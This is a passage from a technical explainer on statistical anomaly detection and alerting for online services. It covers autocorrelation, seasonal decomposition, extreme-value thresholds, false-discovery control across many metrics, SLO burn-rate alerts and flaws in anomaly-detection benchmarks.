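Residual charts detect some faults better than others. *Assignable causes and autocorrelation* points out that a fault may be subject to the same inertia as ordinary variation. If each minute's new disturbance is 5 errors higher and φ = 0.5, the error count climbs gradually until it is 10 higher, while every residual is 5 higher from the start. Polunchenko and Raghavan (2017), in *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev–Roberts Procedure*, show that detecting this kind of change is equivalent to detecting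 a shift in independent data, so the theorems on the CUSUM's optimality apply to the residuals.

A detector can identify sudden jumps by the pattern that forecast recovery leaves in the residuals. In *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection*, Fan, Fearnhead and colleagues (2026) adapted the generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) test for a full shift in the first residual and a changed shift afterwards. In simulations on correlated data, the adapted test had more power to detect changes than tests that assume independence. Its average computation per reading grows only with the logarithm of the number of readings, so it is practical for the telecommunications data that motivated it. It still needs a training period without changes, which a busy service may not have.

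Guarantees for more general kinds of dependence are still incomplete. *Conformal changepoint localization* (2026), which gives a method for estimating when changes occurred, leaves these guarantees to future research.

### Daily cycles, holidays and deployments

The second assumption is a stable mean, but most services are busier by day than by night. Suppose a service's errors swing smoothly between 60 a minute at night and 140 in the afternoon, averaging 100 overall, with a standard deviation of 10 around that cycle. The error-count CUSUM, which subtracts 105 from each reading, would raise an alarm within about three minutes at every afternoon peak.

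Estimating σ from the whole day gives 30 instead of 10, because it counts the daily cycle as random variation. The 3σ limit is then 190, which stops the afternoon alarms, but errors could triple from 60 to 180 at night without crossing it.

Operators can keep a separate baseline for each time of the week. With five-minute readings, a week has 2,016 time slots, and 12 weeks of history give only 12 readings per slot. An estimate of the standard deviation (σ) from 12 readings is typically wrong by about a fifth, which is enough to change the false-alarm rate greatly. Pooling neighbouring slots gives steadier estimates but blurs sharp events, such as a job that starts on the hour.

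Holidays break the weekly pattern. A public holiday on a Monday may look like a Sunday, so the usual Monday baseline makes normal holiday traffic look like an outage. If the holiday's readings then enter the baseline, the following Monday can look like a surge. Deployments can change a metric permanently. A new version of a program may log twice as many harmless errors as the old one, which makes the old baseline out of date. Operators can supply a calendar and a record of deployments, but muting alarms around each deployment would hide the faults that deployments cause.

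### How STL separates a cycle from a trend

Seasonal-trend decomposition using LOESS (STL), which Cleveland and colleagues published in 1990, splits a series into three parts that add up to the original: a repeating seasonal component, a slowly changing trend and a remainder. LOESS is a smoothing method that fits a line or curve to the readings around each point and gives the nearest ones the most weight. For a daily cycle, STL works like this:

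1. Subtract the current estimate of the trend, which starts at zero.
2. Take all readings from the same time of day, such as every reading at 09:00, and smooth them from one day to the next. Do this for each time of day.
3. Smooth the combined result over about a day and subtract this smooth curve. This leaves the seasonal component and returns any change in the overall level to the trend.
4. Subtract the seasonal component from the original data and smooth what is left. This is the new trend.

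The software repeats these steps until the estimates settle. Ripley's *stl*, the manual for a widely used implementation, also lists outer "robustness" iterations. These give less weight to readings with large remainders, so a single spike has little effect on the trend or the cycle.

A detector can then test the remainder, but STL may have already absorbed the change into the trend. With one-minute readings and a daily cycle, the usual trend window covers at least a day and a half. Suppose errors jump at noon on Tuesday and stay high, and an engineer decomposes the series on Thursday. The smoother turns the jump into a ramp that begins before noon on Tuesday. The remainder dips before the fault starts, rises just afterward, and then returns to about zero while the fault continues.

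A live system has no later readings to smooth with, so the end of the trend depends heavily on the newest readings and shifts towards the faulty values. The robustness weights delay this, but they offer less protection once faulty readings fill much of the window. The seasonal component can absorb faults too. If a backup job fails at 02:00 every night, the extra errors gradually become part of the expected cycle.

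Testing both the trend and the remainder for jumps catches some of these faults, although smoothing blurs the jump and delays detection. Another option is to estimate the cycle from earlier weeks only and subtract it from the current raw reading. The current fault then can't change its own baseline, but a holiday or any other difference from earlier weeks shows up as a possible fault.

### Slow requests and bursts of errors

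Latency breaks the third assumption, a roughly normal distribution. Most requests finish quickly but a few take very long, so the distribution has a heavy right tail. Suppose the median is 100 milliseconds and the natural logarithm of latency is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is then 165 milliseconds, the standard deviation is 216 and the upper 3σ limit is about 813. About 1.8% of ordinary requests exceed that limit, 13 times the share expected under a normal distribution. The lower limit is negative, so the chart can never detect a fall in latency.

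Averaging many requests brings the distribution closer to normal, but slowly when the tail is heavy. It can also hide a fault that affects only a few users. If the tail is heavy enough, the variance is infinite and the estimate of σ never converges, however much data the operators collect.

The Poisson formula for error counts sets the variance equal to the mean, which is right when errors arrive independently. If each failed request causes three failed retries in the same minute, errors arrive four at a time, and a mean of 100 errors a minute has a variance of 400 instead of 100. Statisticians call such counts overdispersed. The Poisson 3σ limit of 130 would produce a false alarm about every ten hours if errors were independent, but with these bursts it produces one about every 14 minutes. Estimating the variance from the data raises the limit to 160, but the alert then misses smaller faults.

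Distribution-free charts don't require a formula for the whole distribution. In *Distribution-Free Exceedance CUSUM Control Charts for Location*, Chakraborti builds a CUSUM from exceedance statistics, which depend on how many readings pass a reference value, not how far they pass it, so one enormous reading can't trigger the alarm by its size alone. In the abstract, Chakraborti recommends these statistics over rank-based ones for some heavy-tailed or right-skewed data.

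### Thresholds from the tail of the data

A quantile threshold needs no formula either. An engineer sorts past readings and chooses a level that, say, only 0.1% of them exceeded. This works for moderately rare events but needs a lot of data for very rare ones. To allow one false alarm in 30 days of one-minute readings, the threshold must be a level that only one reading in 43,200 exceeds. A month of history contains about one such reading, so the threshold would depend almost entirely on it.

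Extreme-value theory estimates such levels by fitting a curve to the tail and extending it. Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, use about 1,000 readings to start. They set a preliminary level t at the 98th percentile and record how far each higher reading exceeds it. For a wide range of distributions, these excesses approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, which has a scale s and a shape γ. A positive γ means a heavy tail. The alarm threshold is

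threshold = t + (s/γ) × [(qn/N)^(−γ) − 1]

where q is the acceptable probability of exceeding the threshold, n is the number of readings and N is the number above t.

For example, suppose 20 of 1,000 latencies exceed t = 780 milliseconds, with s = 300 and γ = 0.3. For q = 0.0001, the threshold is about 4,680 milliseconds, but with γ = 0.2 it would be about 3,610. Twenty excesses can't reliably distinguish these two values of γ, so the estimate is uncertain by more than a second. A lower t supplies more excesses but includes ordinary readings that don't follow the tail's shape.

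The streaming version, SPOT, raises an alarm for any reading above the threshold and leaves that reading out of later estimates. If a reading falls between t and the threshold, SPOT adds it to the recorded excesses and refits the tail. Siffer and colleagues tested SPOT on network traffic, looking for scans that send many connection requests. With q = 0.0001, SPOT found 86% of the malicious flows with a false-positive rate below 4%.

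The choice of q still determines the alert workload. At one reading a minute, q = 0.0001 means about one false alarm a week for each metric. The theory also assumes independent readings. In correlated data, extreme readings tend to come in clusters, so one slow spell can produce several alarms.

Siffer and colleagues also offer DSPOT, a variant for drifting data that subtracts a moving average before fitting the tail. In a test on satellite measurements of a magnetic field, large upward peaks became less common halfway through, but the upper threshold stayed high because the software kept all the earlier peaks. Keeping only recent peaks would solve this but leave fewer readings for estimating the tail.

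### When the baseline absorbs the fault

Re-estimating the baseline is the usual way to handle cycles, deployments and gradual growth, but it also makes a slow failure look normal. Suppose the error rate starts at 100 a minute and rises by 0.01 every minute, doubling in a week. With a fixed baseline, the error-count CUSUM signals after about ten and a half hours, ignoring random variation.

Suppose the software updates the baseline every minute by moving it 1% of the way towards the latest reading. The baseline soon rises as fast as the error count and stays only one error behind it, well below the CUSUM's allowance of 5. By Siegmund's formula, an alarm takes six days or more on average, and by then the error count has nearly doubled.

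Leaving out readings that triggered an alarm, as DSPOT does, protects the baseline from large, sudden faults but not from a slow failure that never crosses the threshold. If a deployment harmlessly and permanently raises the normal level above the threshold, every new reading triggers an alarm and stays out of the baseline, so the alarm continues until someone resets it.

A slower baseline detects slow failures better but takes longer to adjust to legitimate changes. Comparing each reading with the same hour a week earlier also helps detect a leak that develops over hours, though a leak that grows by 1% a week would still be hard to see. Operators can guard against the slowest failures with a second rule whose threshold stays fixed as the metric drifts, such as an alert on the share of the error budget used. That rule fires only after the failure has used a meaningful part of the budget.

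## False alarms when thousands of metrics are watched

The charts so far have each watched one metric. A large service reports thousands of them, and their false alarms add up. Suppose a company tests 10,000 independent, normally distributed metrics once a minute against 3σ limits. When nothing is wrong, each reading has a 0.27% chance of falling outside the limits, so the company gets

10,000 × 0.0027 = 27 false alarms a minute

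or 38,880 a day. Some companies watch far more than that (Meta monitors about 800,000 series).

Switching to a better chart doesn't solve the problem by itself. The error-count CUSUM averaged 30 days between false alarms, but 10,000 such charts would raise about 333 false alarms a day. For the whole company to average one false alarm every 30 days, each chart would have to average more than 800 years between false alarms.

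In theory, this adds little detection delay. Delay grows only with the logarithm of the false-alarm interval, so by Siegmund's formula the average delay for a 1σ shift rises from 18 minutes to 36. A Shewhart chart with the same false-alarm rate would take more than three years to detect the same shift. But this relies on the formula being accurate for events so rare that nobody has enough history to check it. If neighbouring readings have the correlation of 0.5 used in the previous section, each chart raises a false alarm about every three days instead of every 800 years, and the company again gets roughly 3,000 false alarms a day.

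### Correcting for many tests at once

Statisticians call this the multiple-comparisons problem, and most of their remedies start from p-values. A metric's p-value is the probability, if nothing has changed, of a reading at least as extreme as the latest one. Suppose ten metrics give these p-values in the same minute, sorted from the smallest:

0.0004, 0.003, 0.009, 0.021, 0.024, 0.041, 0.27, 0.46, 0.68, 0.91

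With no correction, a test at the 5% level flags the first six.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% equally among the ten tests, so it flags only the two p-values at or below 0.005. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in the batch to at most 5%, no matter how the metrics depend on one another. With 10,000 metrics, the threshold falls to 0.000005, equivalent to control limits at about 4.6σ, and a modest fault in a single metric will usually go undetected.

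The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits something else, the false discovery rate. This is the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, counting the share as zero when there are none. It works like this:

1. Sort the p-values and number them from the smallest.
2. Give the p-value at rank r a limit of 0.05 × r/10. The limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and so on.
3. Find the highest rank whose p-value is within its limit. Flag that metric and every metric ranked before it.

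Here the fifth p-value, 0.024, is within its limit of 0.025, and no later one is within its own limit, so the procedure flags five metrics. It flags the fourth even though that p-value, 0.021, is over its limit of 0.020. It does this because several small p-values together suggest that something has changed, and one more false alarm among several true ones raises the overall share of false alarms only a little.

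That extra tolerance disappears when nothing is wrong. Every alarm is then false, so the share of false alarms is 100% in any batch that raises one, and keeping the average share at 5% means raising alarms in at most 5% of batches. Bonferroni gives the same limit. Nothing is wrong during most minutes in a healthy service, so a company that ran either correction afresh every minute could get false alarms in up to 5% of the minutes in a day, which is 72.

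### Tests that never end

Monitoring produces a new batch of tests every minute, indefinitely. An online procedure sets the limit for each test as it arrives, without knowing the p-values still to come. One of the simplest is LOND, and *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* (2018) includes a version for a known number of tests. With ten tests and a 5% target, the limit is

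0.005 × (alarms so far + 1)

Suppose the same ten p-values arrive in the order 0.27, 0.021, 0.0004, 0.68, 0.003, 0.009, 0.041, 0.91, 0.024, 0.46. The first two are above the starting limit of 0.005. The third raises an alarm, which lifts the limit to 0.010. The fifth and sixth also raise alarms, lifting the limit to 0.020, so the later 0.024 narrowly misses it. LOND flags three metrics, one more than Bonferroni and two fewer than Benjamini–Hochberg.

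If the tests never end, equal shares of the 5% would all be zero, so the shares have to shrink over time. Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues (2021), in *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series*, describe a widely used rule of this type called LORD. Its limit for test t is

w₀(γₜ − γₜ₋ρ₁) + α(γₜ₋ρ₁ + γₜ₋ρ₂ + ...)

Here α is the target rate, w₀ is a starting allowance smaller than α, and ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on are the times of past alarms. The γ values decrease and add up to 1, and γ is zero for any time before the first test. Until the first alarm, the limit is w₀γₜ. Each alarm then adds a new allowance, which also shrinks over time.

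During a long quiet spell the limit falls towards zero, and after that even a severe fault may raise no alarm. This problem is known as "alpha-death". With w₀ = 0.025 and the simple series γₜ = 1/(t(t + 1)), the limit falls to about one in 83 million after one quiet day of testing once a minute. Standard series also shrink, but more slowly.

Rebjock and colleagues prevent this by gradually discounting old tests and old alarms, which keeps the limit above a fixed floor. In their simulations with anomalies as rare as one reading in 10,000, the older rules detected almost nothing, while the discounted rules still detected anomalies but with lower precision over the whole series.

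The floor is αη(1 − δ), where δ is the discount per test and η is a smoothing constant. With the simulation's values of α = 0.1 and δ = 0.99, and with η = 1, the floor is 0.001. A metric tested every minute would then raise about 1.4 false alarms a day, and 10,000 metrics would raise about 14,400. This doesn't violate the guarantee, because the discounted rate mostly reflects the last hundred or so tests and a single metric raises no alarm in most stretches of that length, but an on-call engineer still receives the alarms from every stretch.

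In a further simulation, Rebjock and colleagues found that the discounted rules and a fixed threshold have similar precision-recall curves, so the rules don't detect more at the same precision. Unlike a fixed threshold, though, the rules let operators choose a target precision in advance without labelled incidents.

The rules depend on valid p-values. When Rebjock and colleagues tried them on real server data, the ordinary false discovery rate did not follow the target closely, though the discounted rate came much closer. Their forecaster was deliberately naive. It assumed that readings were normally distributed and kept the smallest p-value across all the metrics at each moment. With ten independent metrics, the smallest p-value falls below 1% nearly 10% of the time when nothing is wrong, so the p-values had a multiple-comparisons problem before the rules were applied.

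These procedures also count flagged readings rather than the incidents an engineer would count. *Structure-Adaptive Sequential Testing for Online False Discovery Rate Control* (2020) applies several online rules to New York taxi counts that contain a few labelled anomalies. A version of LORD flagged 178 readings inside the labelled periods. At a 5% target, 178 correct flags allow about nine false ones, which could fall on nine different days. After one long incident, a procedure can therefore raise a series of false alarms and still meet its target.

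### Stopping at the first alarm

A false-discovery guarantee that holds at every fixed time may still fail when an alarm sounds, which is when people act on it. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that if a procedure has a finite average run length, its false discovery rate at the first alarm is 100% when nothing has changed. This is because the procedure is certain to raise an alarm eventually, and any alarm is false if there has been no change.

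They also simulated 100 metrics for 400 readings with no change in any of them. A CUSUM procedure that held the false discovery rate to 5% at each fixed time raised a false alarm in 91% of runs.

Their alternative measure, "error over patience", divides the error rate by the expected length of monitoring. A limit of 1 in 43,200 per minute, for example, guarantees an average of at least 30 days before the first false alarm when nothing changes. To meet such a limit, they keep a Shiryaev–Roberts statistic for each metric (a running total of the evidence for a change, summed over all its possible starting points) and apply a version of Benjamini–Hochberg to these totals. In their simulation, a metric needed a total of 800,000 to raise an alarm alone, but only 160,000 if four others also reached that level.

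The table shows how much the correction delays detection of a 0.5σ shift. The delay is the mean number of readings until a rule has flagged 80% of the metrics that changed.

| Correction for 100 metrics | Chance of a false alarm in 400 readings with no change | Delay when 10 metrics change | Delay when 50 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 61 | 68 |
| Bonferroni type | 3% | 104 | 112 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg type | 3% | 85 | 77 |

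Dandapanthula and Ramdas's method avoids much of the detection delay that a Bonferroni correction adds, especially when many metrics change together, as they often do during a large incident in an online service.

### When metrics move together

Correlation between metrics leaves the average number of false alarms unchanged but bunches them together. Suppose the 10,000 metrics form 100 groups, and all 100 metrics in a group move identically. The company still averages 27 false alarms a minute at 3σ, but they arrive in bursts of 100, about one every four minutes. Merging alerts that share a cause would turn each burst into a single notification.

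The Bonferroni guarantee holds under any correlation, but the correction becomes needlessly strict, because in this example it adjusts for 10,000 tests when there are really only 100. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation, but it applies only to an average, so strongly correlated metrics may give no false alarms for weeks and then a minute in which every alarm is false.

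A stricter version by Benjamini and Yekutieli works for any kind of dependence between tests. It divides each limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., with as many terms as there are tests. For the ten tests in the worked example, the divisor is 2.93, and the number of flagged metrics drops from five to two. For 10,000 tests, the divisor is 9.8.

In an endless series the divisor grows without bound, so Rebjock and colleagues assume instead that each p-value depends only on a fixed number of recent ones. Under their rule, an alarm can raise later limits only after that many further tests. This delay may be unnecessary when the correlation is positive, because *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON Under Positive, Local Dependence* (2021) shows that LORD keeps its original guarantee for p-values with positive, short-range dependence.

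No correction helps on a holiday, when every metric really has moved away from its baseline.

### One alarm from many streams

An operator may only need to know that at least one metric has changed, and can find out which afterwards. Multi-stream change detection combines the evidence from all the metrics into one alarm. The simplest method runs a CUSUM on each metric and signals when the largest crosses a threshold. Another adds up the CUSUMs and signals when the total is high enough.

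Liu, Zhang and Mei (2016), in *Scalable SUM-Shrinkage Schemes for Distributed Monitoring Large-Scale Data Streams*, compared these methods on 100 simulated, independent streams. They set every method to average 5,000 readings between false alarms and then raised the mean of some streams by 1σ. The last column shows a compromise that subtracts 4.6 from each CUSUM, drops any negative results and adds up the rest.

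| Streams that change | Delay, largest CUSUM | Delay, sum of CUSUMs | Delay, sum after subtracting 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.3 | 52.1 | 25.2 |
| 3 | 16.3 | 21.8 | 13.8 |
| 5 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 11.1 |
| 10 | 12.4 | 8.7 | 8.4 |
| 20 | 10.9 | 5.2 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 8.7 | 2.0 | 4.4 |

The maximum detects a fault in one stream more than twice as fast as the sum, but if every stream changes, the sum needs only two readings. The maximum's threshold is 11.3, and after a 1σ shift a CUSUM climbs by about 0.5 per reading, so it takes about 23 readings to get there. The sum's threshold is 88.7 because the CUSUMs of 100 unchanged streams already add up to a large and variable total. In 52 readings, one changed stream adds about 26 to the sum, and the rest is noise from the other 99. If all 100 streams change, the sum climbs by about 50 per reading.

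This is consistent with Mei (2010), who proved in *Efficient scalable schemes for monitoring a large number of data streams* that the sum approaches the shortest possible delay for every combination of changed streams as false alarms become extremely rare. In that limit, the threshold is so high that the noise from idle streams hardly matters. Halme and Koivunen (2026) explain in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* that the sum is optimal only to a first approximation, and with many streams the remaining terms can be larger than the leading one.

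The compromise in the last column is never far from the better of the two at the sparse end, and it beats both when three to ten streams change. Xie and Siegmund (2013), in *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection*, reach a similar result by assuming that some fraction p₀ of the streams will change. A stream whose evidence for a change is y then contributes

log(1 − p₀ + p₀eʸ)

With p₀ = 0.1, evidence of 1 adds only 0.16 to the total, while evidence of 10 adds 7.7, so the formula suppresses noise and keeps most of a strong signal. In Xie and Siegmund's simulations of 100 streams, this method detected a 1σ shift after about 32 readings when one stream changed, 7 when ten did and 3 when fifty did. The true fraction of streams that change doesn't have to match p₀ closely. For very sparse or very widespread changes, Xie and Siegmund suggest running two versions together, each with a different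 p₀. With 400 streams, two of which shifted by 1σ, a pair with p₀ = 0.02 and p₀ = 0.33 cut the delay from 27 readings to 23.

Their formula assumes that all affected streams change at the same moment. The sum of CUSUMs doesn't, so it has an advantage when a fault spreads from one service to the next.

Both methods assume that the streams are independent, and adding up correlated metrics can produce serious errors. If every pair of 100 metrics has a correlation of just 0.1, the variance of their sum is about 11 times as large as it would be with no correlation. Liu and colleagues suggest modelling the shared movement first and monitoring what is left over. A combined alarm also doesn't identify which streams changed. Dandapanthula and Ramdas show that identifying them takes longer, because strong evidence about 20 other metrics can confirm that an incident is under way without establishing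 that a given metric has changed.

### Paging on symptoms

Software companies mostly avoid these statistical methods by paging on far fewer metrics. Google recommends paging on service level objectives that measure reliability as customers experience it. A full disk, a faulty release and a broken network link can all make requests fail, so one alarm on the share of failed requests covers all three. The other metrics stay available for diagnosis. If each metric gives a false alarm every 30 days on average, a team that pages on five of them gets one false page about every six days, while a team that pages on 10,000 gets about 333 a day.

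The drawback of alerting on symptoms is that they appear only once users are already suffering, and requests can start failing long after a queue begins to grow. Google's method can also cover queues, because it works for any ratio of bad events to total events. For example, an operator could count a message as bad if it waits longer than a minute, so that a growing queue would count against the target.

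### Deriving the burn-rate alert

The first section described Google's preferred rule for a 99.9% target over 30 days, which pages when errors run at 14.4 times the sustainable rate. That multiple is the burn rate. A burn rate of 1 uses up the error budget in exactly 30 days, and in general

share of budget used = burn rate × time elapsed / 30 days

Google starts from a judgement about damage, that losing 2% of the month's budget in one hour justifies waking someone. Thirty days contain 720 hours, so

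burn rate = 0.02 × 720 / 1 = 14.4

The budget is 0.1% of requests, and the alert threshold is therefore an hourly error rate of 14.4 × 0.1% = 1.44%. If traffic is steady and there were no errors beforehand, the time until the average crosses the threshold is

window × threshold / actual error rate

For a total outage, that is 3,600 seconds × 0.0144, or about 52 seconds. The same arithmetic gives the other thresholds, a burn rate of 6 for using 5% of the budget in six hours and a burn rate of 1 for using 10% in three days.

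| Actual error rate | First rule to fire | Time to alert | Budget used by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | One hour (page) | 52 seconds | 2% |
| 10% | One hour (page) | 9 minutes | 2% |
| 2% | One hour (page) | 43 minutes | 2% |
| 1% | Six hours (page) | 3.6 hours | 5% |
| 0.2% | Three days (ticket) | 36 hours | 10% |

A single rule would miss some serious faults. In Google's example, a rule alerts when the burn rate over one hour reaches 36, which uses 5% of the month's budget. A fault with a burn rate of 35 would never trigger the alert, but it would use up the whole budget in under 21 hours.

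Unlike a control limit, a burn-rate threshold is based on how much harm errors do rather than how unusual they are. This caps the number of pages. If pages from the one-hour rule are at least an hour apart, each represents a separate 2% of the budget, so a service that meets its target can produce at most 50 in 30 days. The naive ten-minute rule in the first section could produce 4,320. But the cap applies to each service separately, so a company with 100 services could in theory receive 5,000 pages in a month in which every service met its target.

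### The second, shorter window

A long window keeps an alert firing after the fault has gone. In Google's extreme example, an alert with a 36-hour window and a 0.1% threshold detects a total outage in 2 minutes and 10 seconds, then keeps firing for about a day and a half. During that time, the engineer can't tell from the alert whether the repair has worked.

The second condition addresses this by requiring the error rate to exceed the same threshold over a window one-twelfth as long. Suppose 15% of requests fail for ten minutes. The five-minute average crosses 1.44% within half a minute, and the one-hour average crosses it after nearly six minutes, which triggers the page. When the errors stop, the short average falls below the threshold in about five minutes and the alert clears, even though the long average stays above the threshold for most of the following hour.

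In that hour, only the short window keeps the alert from firing, and about four seconds of total failure would trigger it again. According to Google's *How to alert on SLOs*, no rule can combine perfect precision, perfect recall, instant detection and instant reset. Even so, Splunk's *Burn rate alerts*, the manual for a commercial monitoring product, lists the same thresholds and one-twelfth windows as Google's.

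### Services with few requests

Burn rates are reliable only when there are enough requests to average. The quiet service in the first section gets ten requests an hour, so a single failure produces a burn rate of 100 and triggers the alert immediately. (Google's text gives 1,000, but its figure of 13.9% of the monthly budget implies 100.)

Such a service handles 7,200 requests in 30 days, and its target allows seven failures. If it fails on 0.05% of requests, half the rate its target allows, it still causes three or four pages a month. A company with 200 such services would again have the multiple-comparisons problem, with about 24 pages a day.

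Google suggests several remedies:

- **Artificial requests** give the monitoring system more data, but they exercise only some of what real users do. If they succeed while real requests fail, they hide the failure.
- **Retries** by the client prevent one brief fault from counting as a failed request.
- **A lower target** makes each failure matter less. At 99%, one failure in ten requests is a burn rate of 10, too low for the one-hour page.
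- **Pooling** combines several small services into one measurement.

Pooling services into one alert involves the same choice as that between the maximum and the sum of CUSUMs. If ten equally busy services share an alert and one of them fails completely, the combined error rate is 10% and the page goes out in nine minutes. With 100 services, the combined rate is 1%, so the one-hour rule never fires and the six-hour rule takes 3.6 hours to fire. Google therefore advises pooling services that are likely to fail together, such as those that share a database.

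Very low and very high targets need different settings too. With a 90% target, a burn rate of 14.4 would mean an error rate of 144%, so the one-hour rule could never fire. With a 99.999% target, a total outage uses up the month's budget in 26 seconds, before many monitoring systems have collected the next sample, so an alert would come too late to protect the target. Google's answer is to limit the damage in advance, for example by releasing each change to 1% of users first. If the change fails completely for those users, the budget lasts 43 minutes, long enough for a person to respond.

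## Learned anomaly detectors and flawed benchmarks

Most of the methods so far detect a kind of change specified in advance, such as a higher mean or too many failed requests. A learned anomaly detector instead builds a model of normal behaviour from past data, then gives each new reading an anomaly score that measures how poorly it fits the model. In principle, this could catch faults that nobody thought to write a rule for, such as a daily cycle that loses its shape while its average stays the same.

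Researchers have published many learned anomaly detectors, often neural networks with impressive test scores. Much of that evidence is unreliable because the test data and scoring rules were flawed. On better tests, some of the simplest methods beat most of the large networks.

### How a detector scores a reading

Forecasting detectors predict the next reading from recent ones and use the forecast error as the anomaly score. If the model forecasts 120 errors and 180 occur, the squared forecast error is 3,600. These detectors work like a residual chart with a more flexible forecaster and, as with that chart, the forecasts adjust to a lasting fault.

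Reconstruction detectors compress a set of readings into fewer numbers and then try to rebuild the original. A model trained only on normal data should rebuild normal patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly. The simplest version uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions in which the data vary most. For example, a server's request rate and processor load might normally rise and fall together, staying about equal after scaling. PCA then describes both with a single number, their position along the line where they are equal. It rebuilds the reading (2, 2) perfectly, but it rebuilds (2, 0) as (1, 1), an error of about 1.4. Neither value in (2, 0) would cross a 3σ limit, but the combination is abnormal. An autoencoder does the same job with a neural network, which can also learn curved relationships. Sub-PCA applies PCA to a single metric by treating several successive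 readings as separate metrics.

Other detectors measure how far new data is from past patterns. *PaAno* (Park and Kang, 2026) uses a small neural network to convert each short stretch of data into a list of numbers, so that similar stretches get similar lists. The detector stores a tenth of the lists from normal training data. It scores a new stretch by the average distance from its list to the three nearest stored lists. Operators can replace old lists with recent ones without retraining the network, but they could then store data from a slow fault, and the fault would start to look normal.

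Pretrained time-series models learn from large datasets from many fields, and operators can apply them to a new metric without further training. They also usually score a reading by forecast or reconstruction error. Liu and Paparrizos (2024), in *The Elephant in the Room*, found that these models struggle with long anomalies. They attribute this weakness mostly to models that forecast one value at a time from a limited stretch of recent data.

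### Four flaws in the popular datasets

In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) examined the datasets most researchers used to compare detectors. These came from Yahoo, NASA, the software company Numenta and a research group whose OMNI collection contains data from 28 servers.

Many of the anomalies were trivial to find. For Yahoo's data, Wu and Keogh wrote one line of code that flags a reading if it jumps too far from the one before, with a limit that can depend on the size of recent jumps. It solved 316 of the 367 series (86%), but only 44 of the 67 that came from real systems. They tuned its settings to each series separately, so it would probably do worse on new data, but the result still shows how easily the labelled anomalies stand out. In about half of the NASA examples, the anomalous values differ from normal ones by orders of magnitude.

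Anomalies are also unrealistically common. In three of the NASA series, one anomalous stretch fills more than half of the test data. One OMNI server has 21 separate anomalies in a short period, and a Yahoo series has two anomalies with a single normal reading between them.

Some labels were wrong or arbitrary. Numenta's New York taxi data has five labelled anomalies: the city marathon, Thanksgiving, Christmas, New Year's Day and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh found at least seven other events that deserved a label just as much, including Independence Day, Labor Day and large street protests. They also attributed the "marathon" anomaly to the clocks changing that day. A detector that found only the unlabelled events would score zero despite finding real disruptions.

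Anomalies in Yahoo's real series tend to come near the end, as Wu and Keogh showed by plotting the position of the last anomaly in each series. Recordings often stop when a system fails, which would explain the bias. Because of this bias, a program that always flags the final reading has an excellent chance of being right.

Wu and Keogh urged researchers to abandon all four datasets, but *A Comprehensive Forecasting-Based Framework for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) still tested its methods on all 58 of Numenta's series.

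### How point adjustment rewards random guesses

Researchers often combine precision and recall into one number, the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the scorer counts every reading separately, a detector that flags only the first minute of a two-hour outage gets very low recall, although that one alert may be all an engineer needs. Point adjustment is meant to fix this by counting a whole anomalous segment as detected if the detector flags at least one reading in it. False alarms still count one reading at a time.

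Suppose a series has 10,000 readings, about a week's worth at one a minute, including five anomalous segments of 100 readings each. A detector flags 2% of readings at random. On average, it flags 10 of the 500 anomalous readings and 190 of the 9,500 normal ones. The chance that it hits a given segment at least once is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Point adjustment therefore raises the expected number of correct detections from 10 to about 434. The F1 scores in the table use these average counts, but the last row counts each segment once.

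| Scoring rule | Correct | False alarms | Missed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every reading separately | 10 | 190 | 490 | 5% | 2% | 0.03 |
| With point adjustment | 434 | 190 | 66 | 70% | 87% | 0.77 |
| Each segment once | 4.3 | 190 | 0.7 | 2% | 87% | 0.04 |

This detector gets a respectable F1 of 0.77 even though it ignores the data and raises 27 false alarms a day. Longer segments inflate the score further. If the 500 anomalous readings formed a single segment, a detector that flagged 0.5% of readings at random would flag at least one of them 92% of the time, and in those cases its adjusted F1 would be about 0.95.

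The same thing happens on real benchmarks. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021) showed that random scores can match the best published detectors under point adjustment. In *Position*, Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that random predictions reached an adjusted F1 of 0.963 on data from a water-treatment plant, higher than all seven published detectors they tested. Without the adjustment, the random predictions fell to 0.218 and PCA scored highest, at 0.833. PCA also led on the other multi-metric datasets in their main comparison.

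Sarfraz and colleagues then trained simple linear models to imitate the deep networks. The imitation of one network, GDN, scored 0.808 on the water-treatment data, compared with 0.810 for the original. On these datasets, at least, the networks' extra complexity added almost nothing. However, the datasets included OMNI's server data, and Sarfraz and colleagues call the water-treatment data unreliable. They also, as is common, chose each method's threshold on the test data, which inflates every unadjusted score.

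### Better datasets and scoring rules

Wu and Keogh's replacement, the UCR archive, has exactly one anomaly in each test series. The detector outputs the most likely location, which is either right or wrong. Some of the anomalies are natural and independently confirmed, such as an irregular heartbeat that also appears on an electrocardiogram. Wu and Keogh created others, for example by inserting a left footstep into a recording of a limping person's right foot. Having one anomaly per series makes results easy to interpret, but it guarantees that there is an anomaly to find, whereas a live monitor has to determine every minute whether anything is wrong. Liu and Paparrizos add that real series often have several anomalies and that the archive leaves some suspicious stretches unlabelled.

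Liu and Paparrizos's benchmark, TSB-AD, contains 1,070 series from 40 datasets, screened for flaws by people and algorithms. Its main measure, VUS-PR, has a maximum of 1 and combines precision and recall across all possible thresholds. It gives partial credit near the edges of an anomaly, so small timing differences matter less. In one of their synthetic examples, random scores get 0.73 with point-adjusted F1 but 0.09 with VUS-PR.

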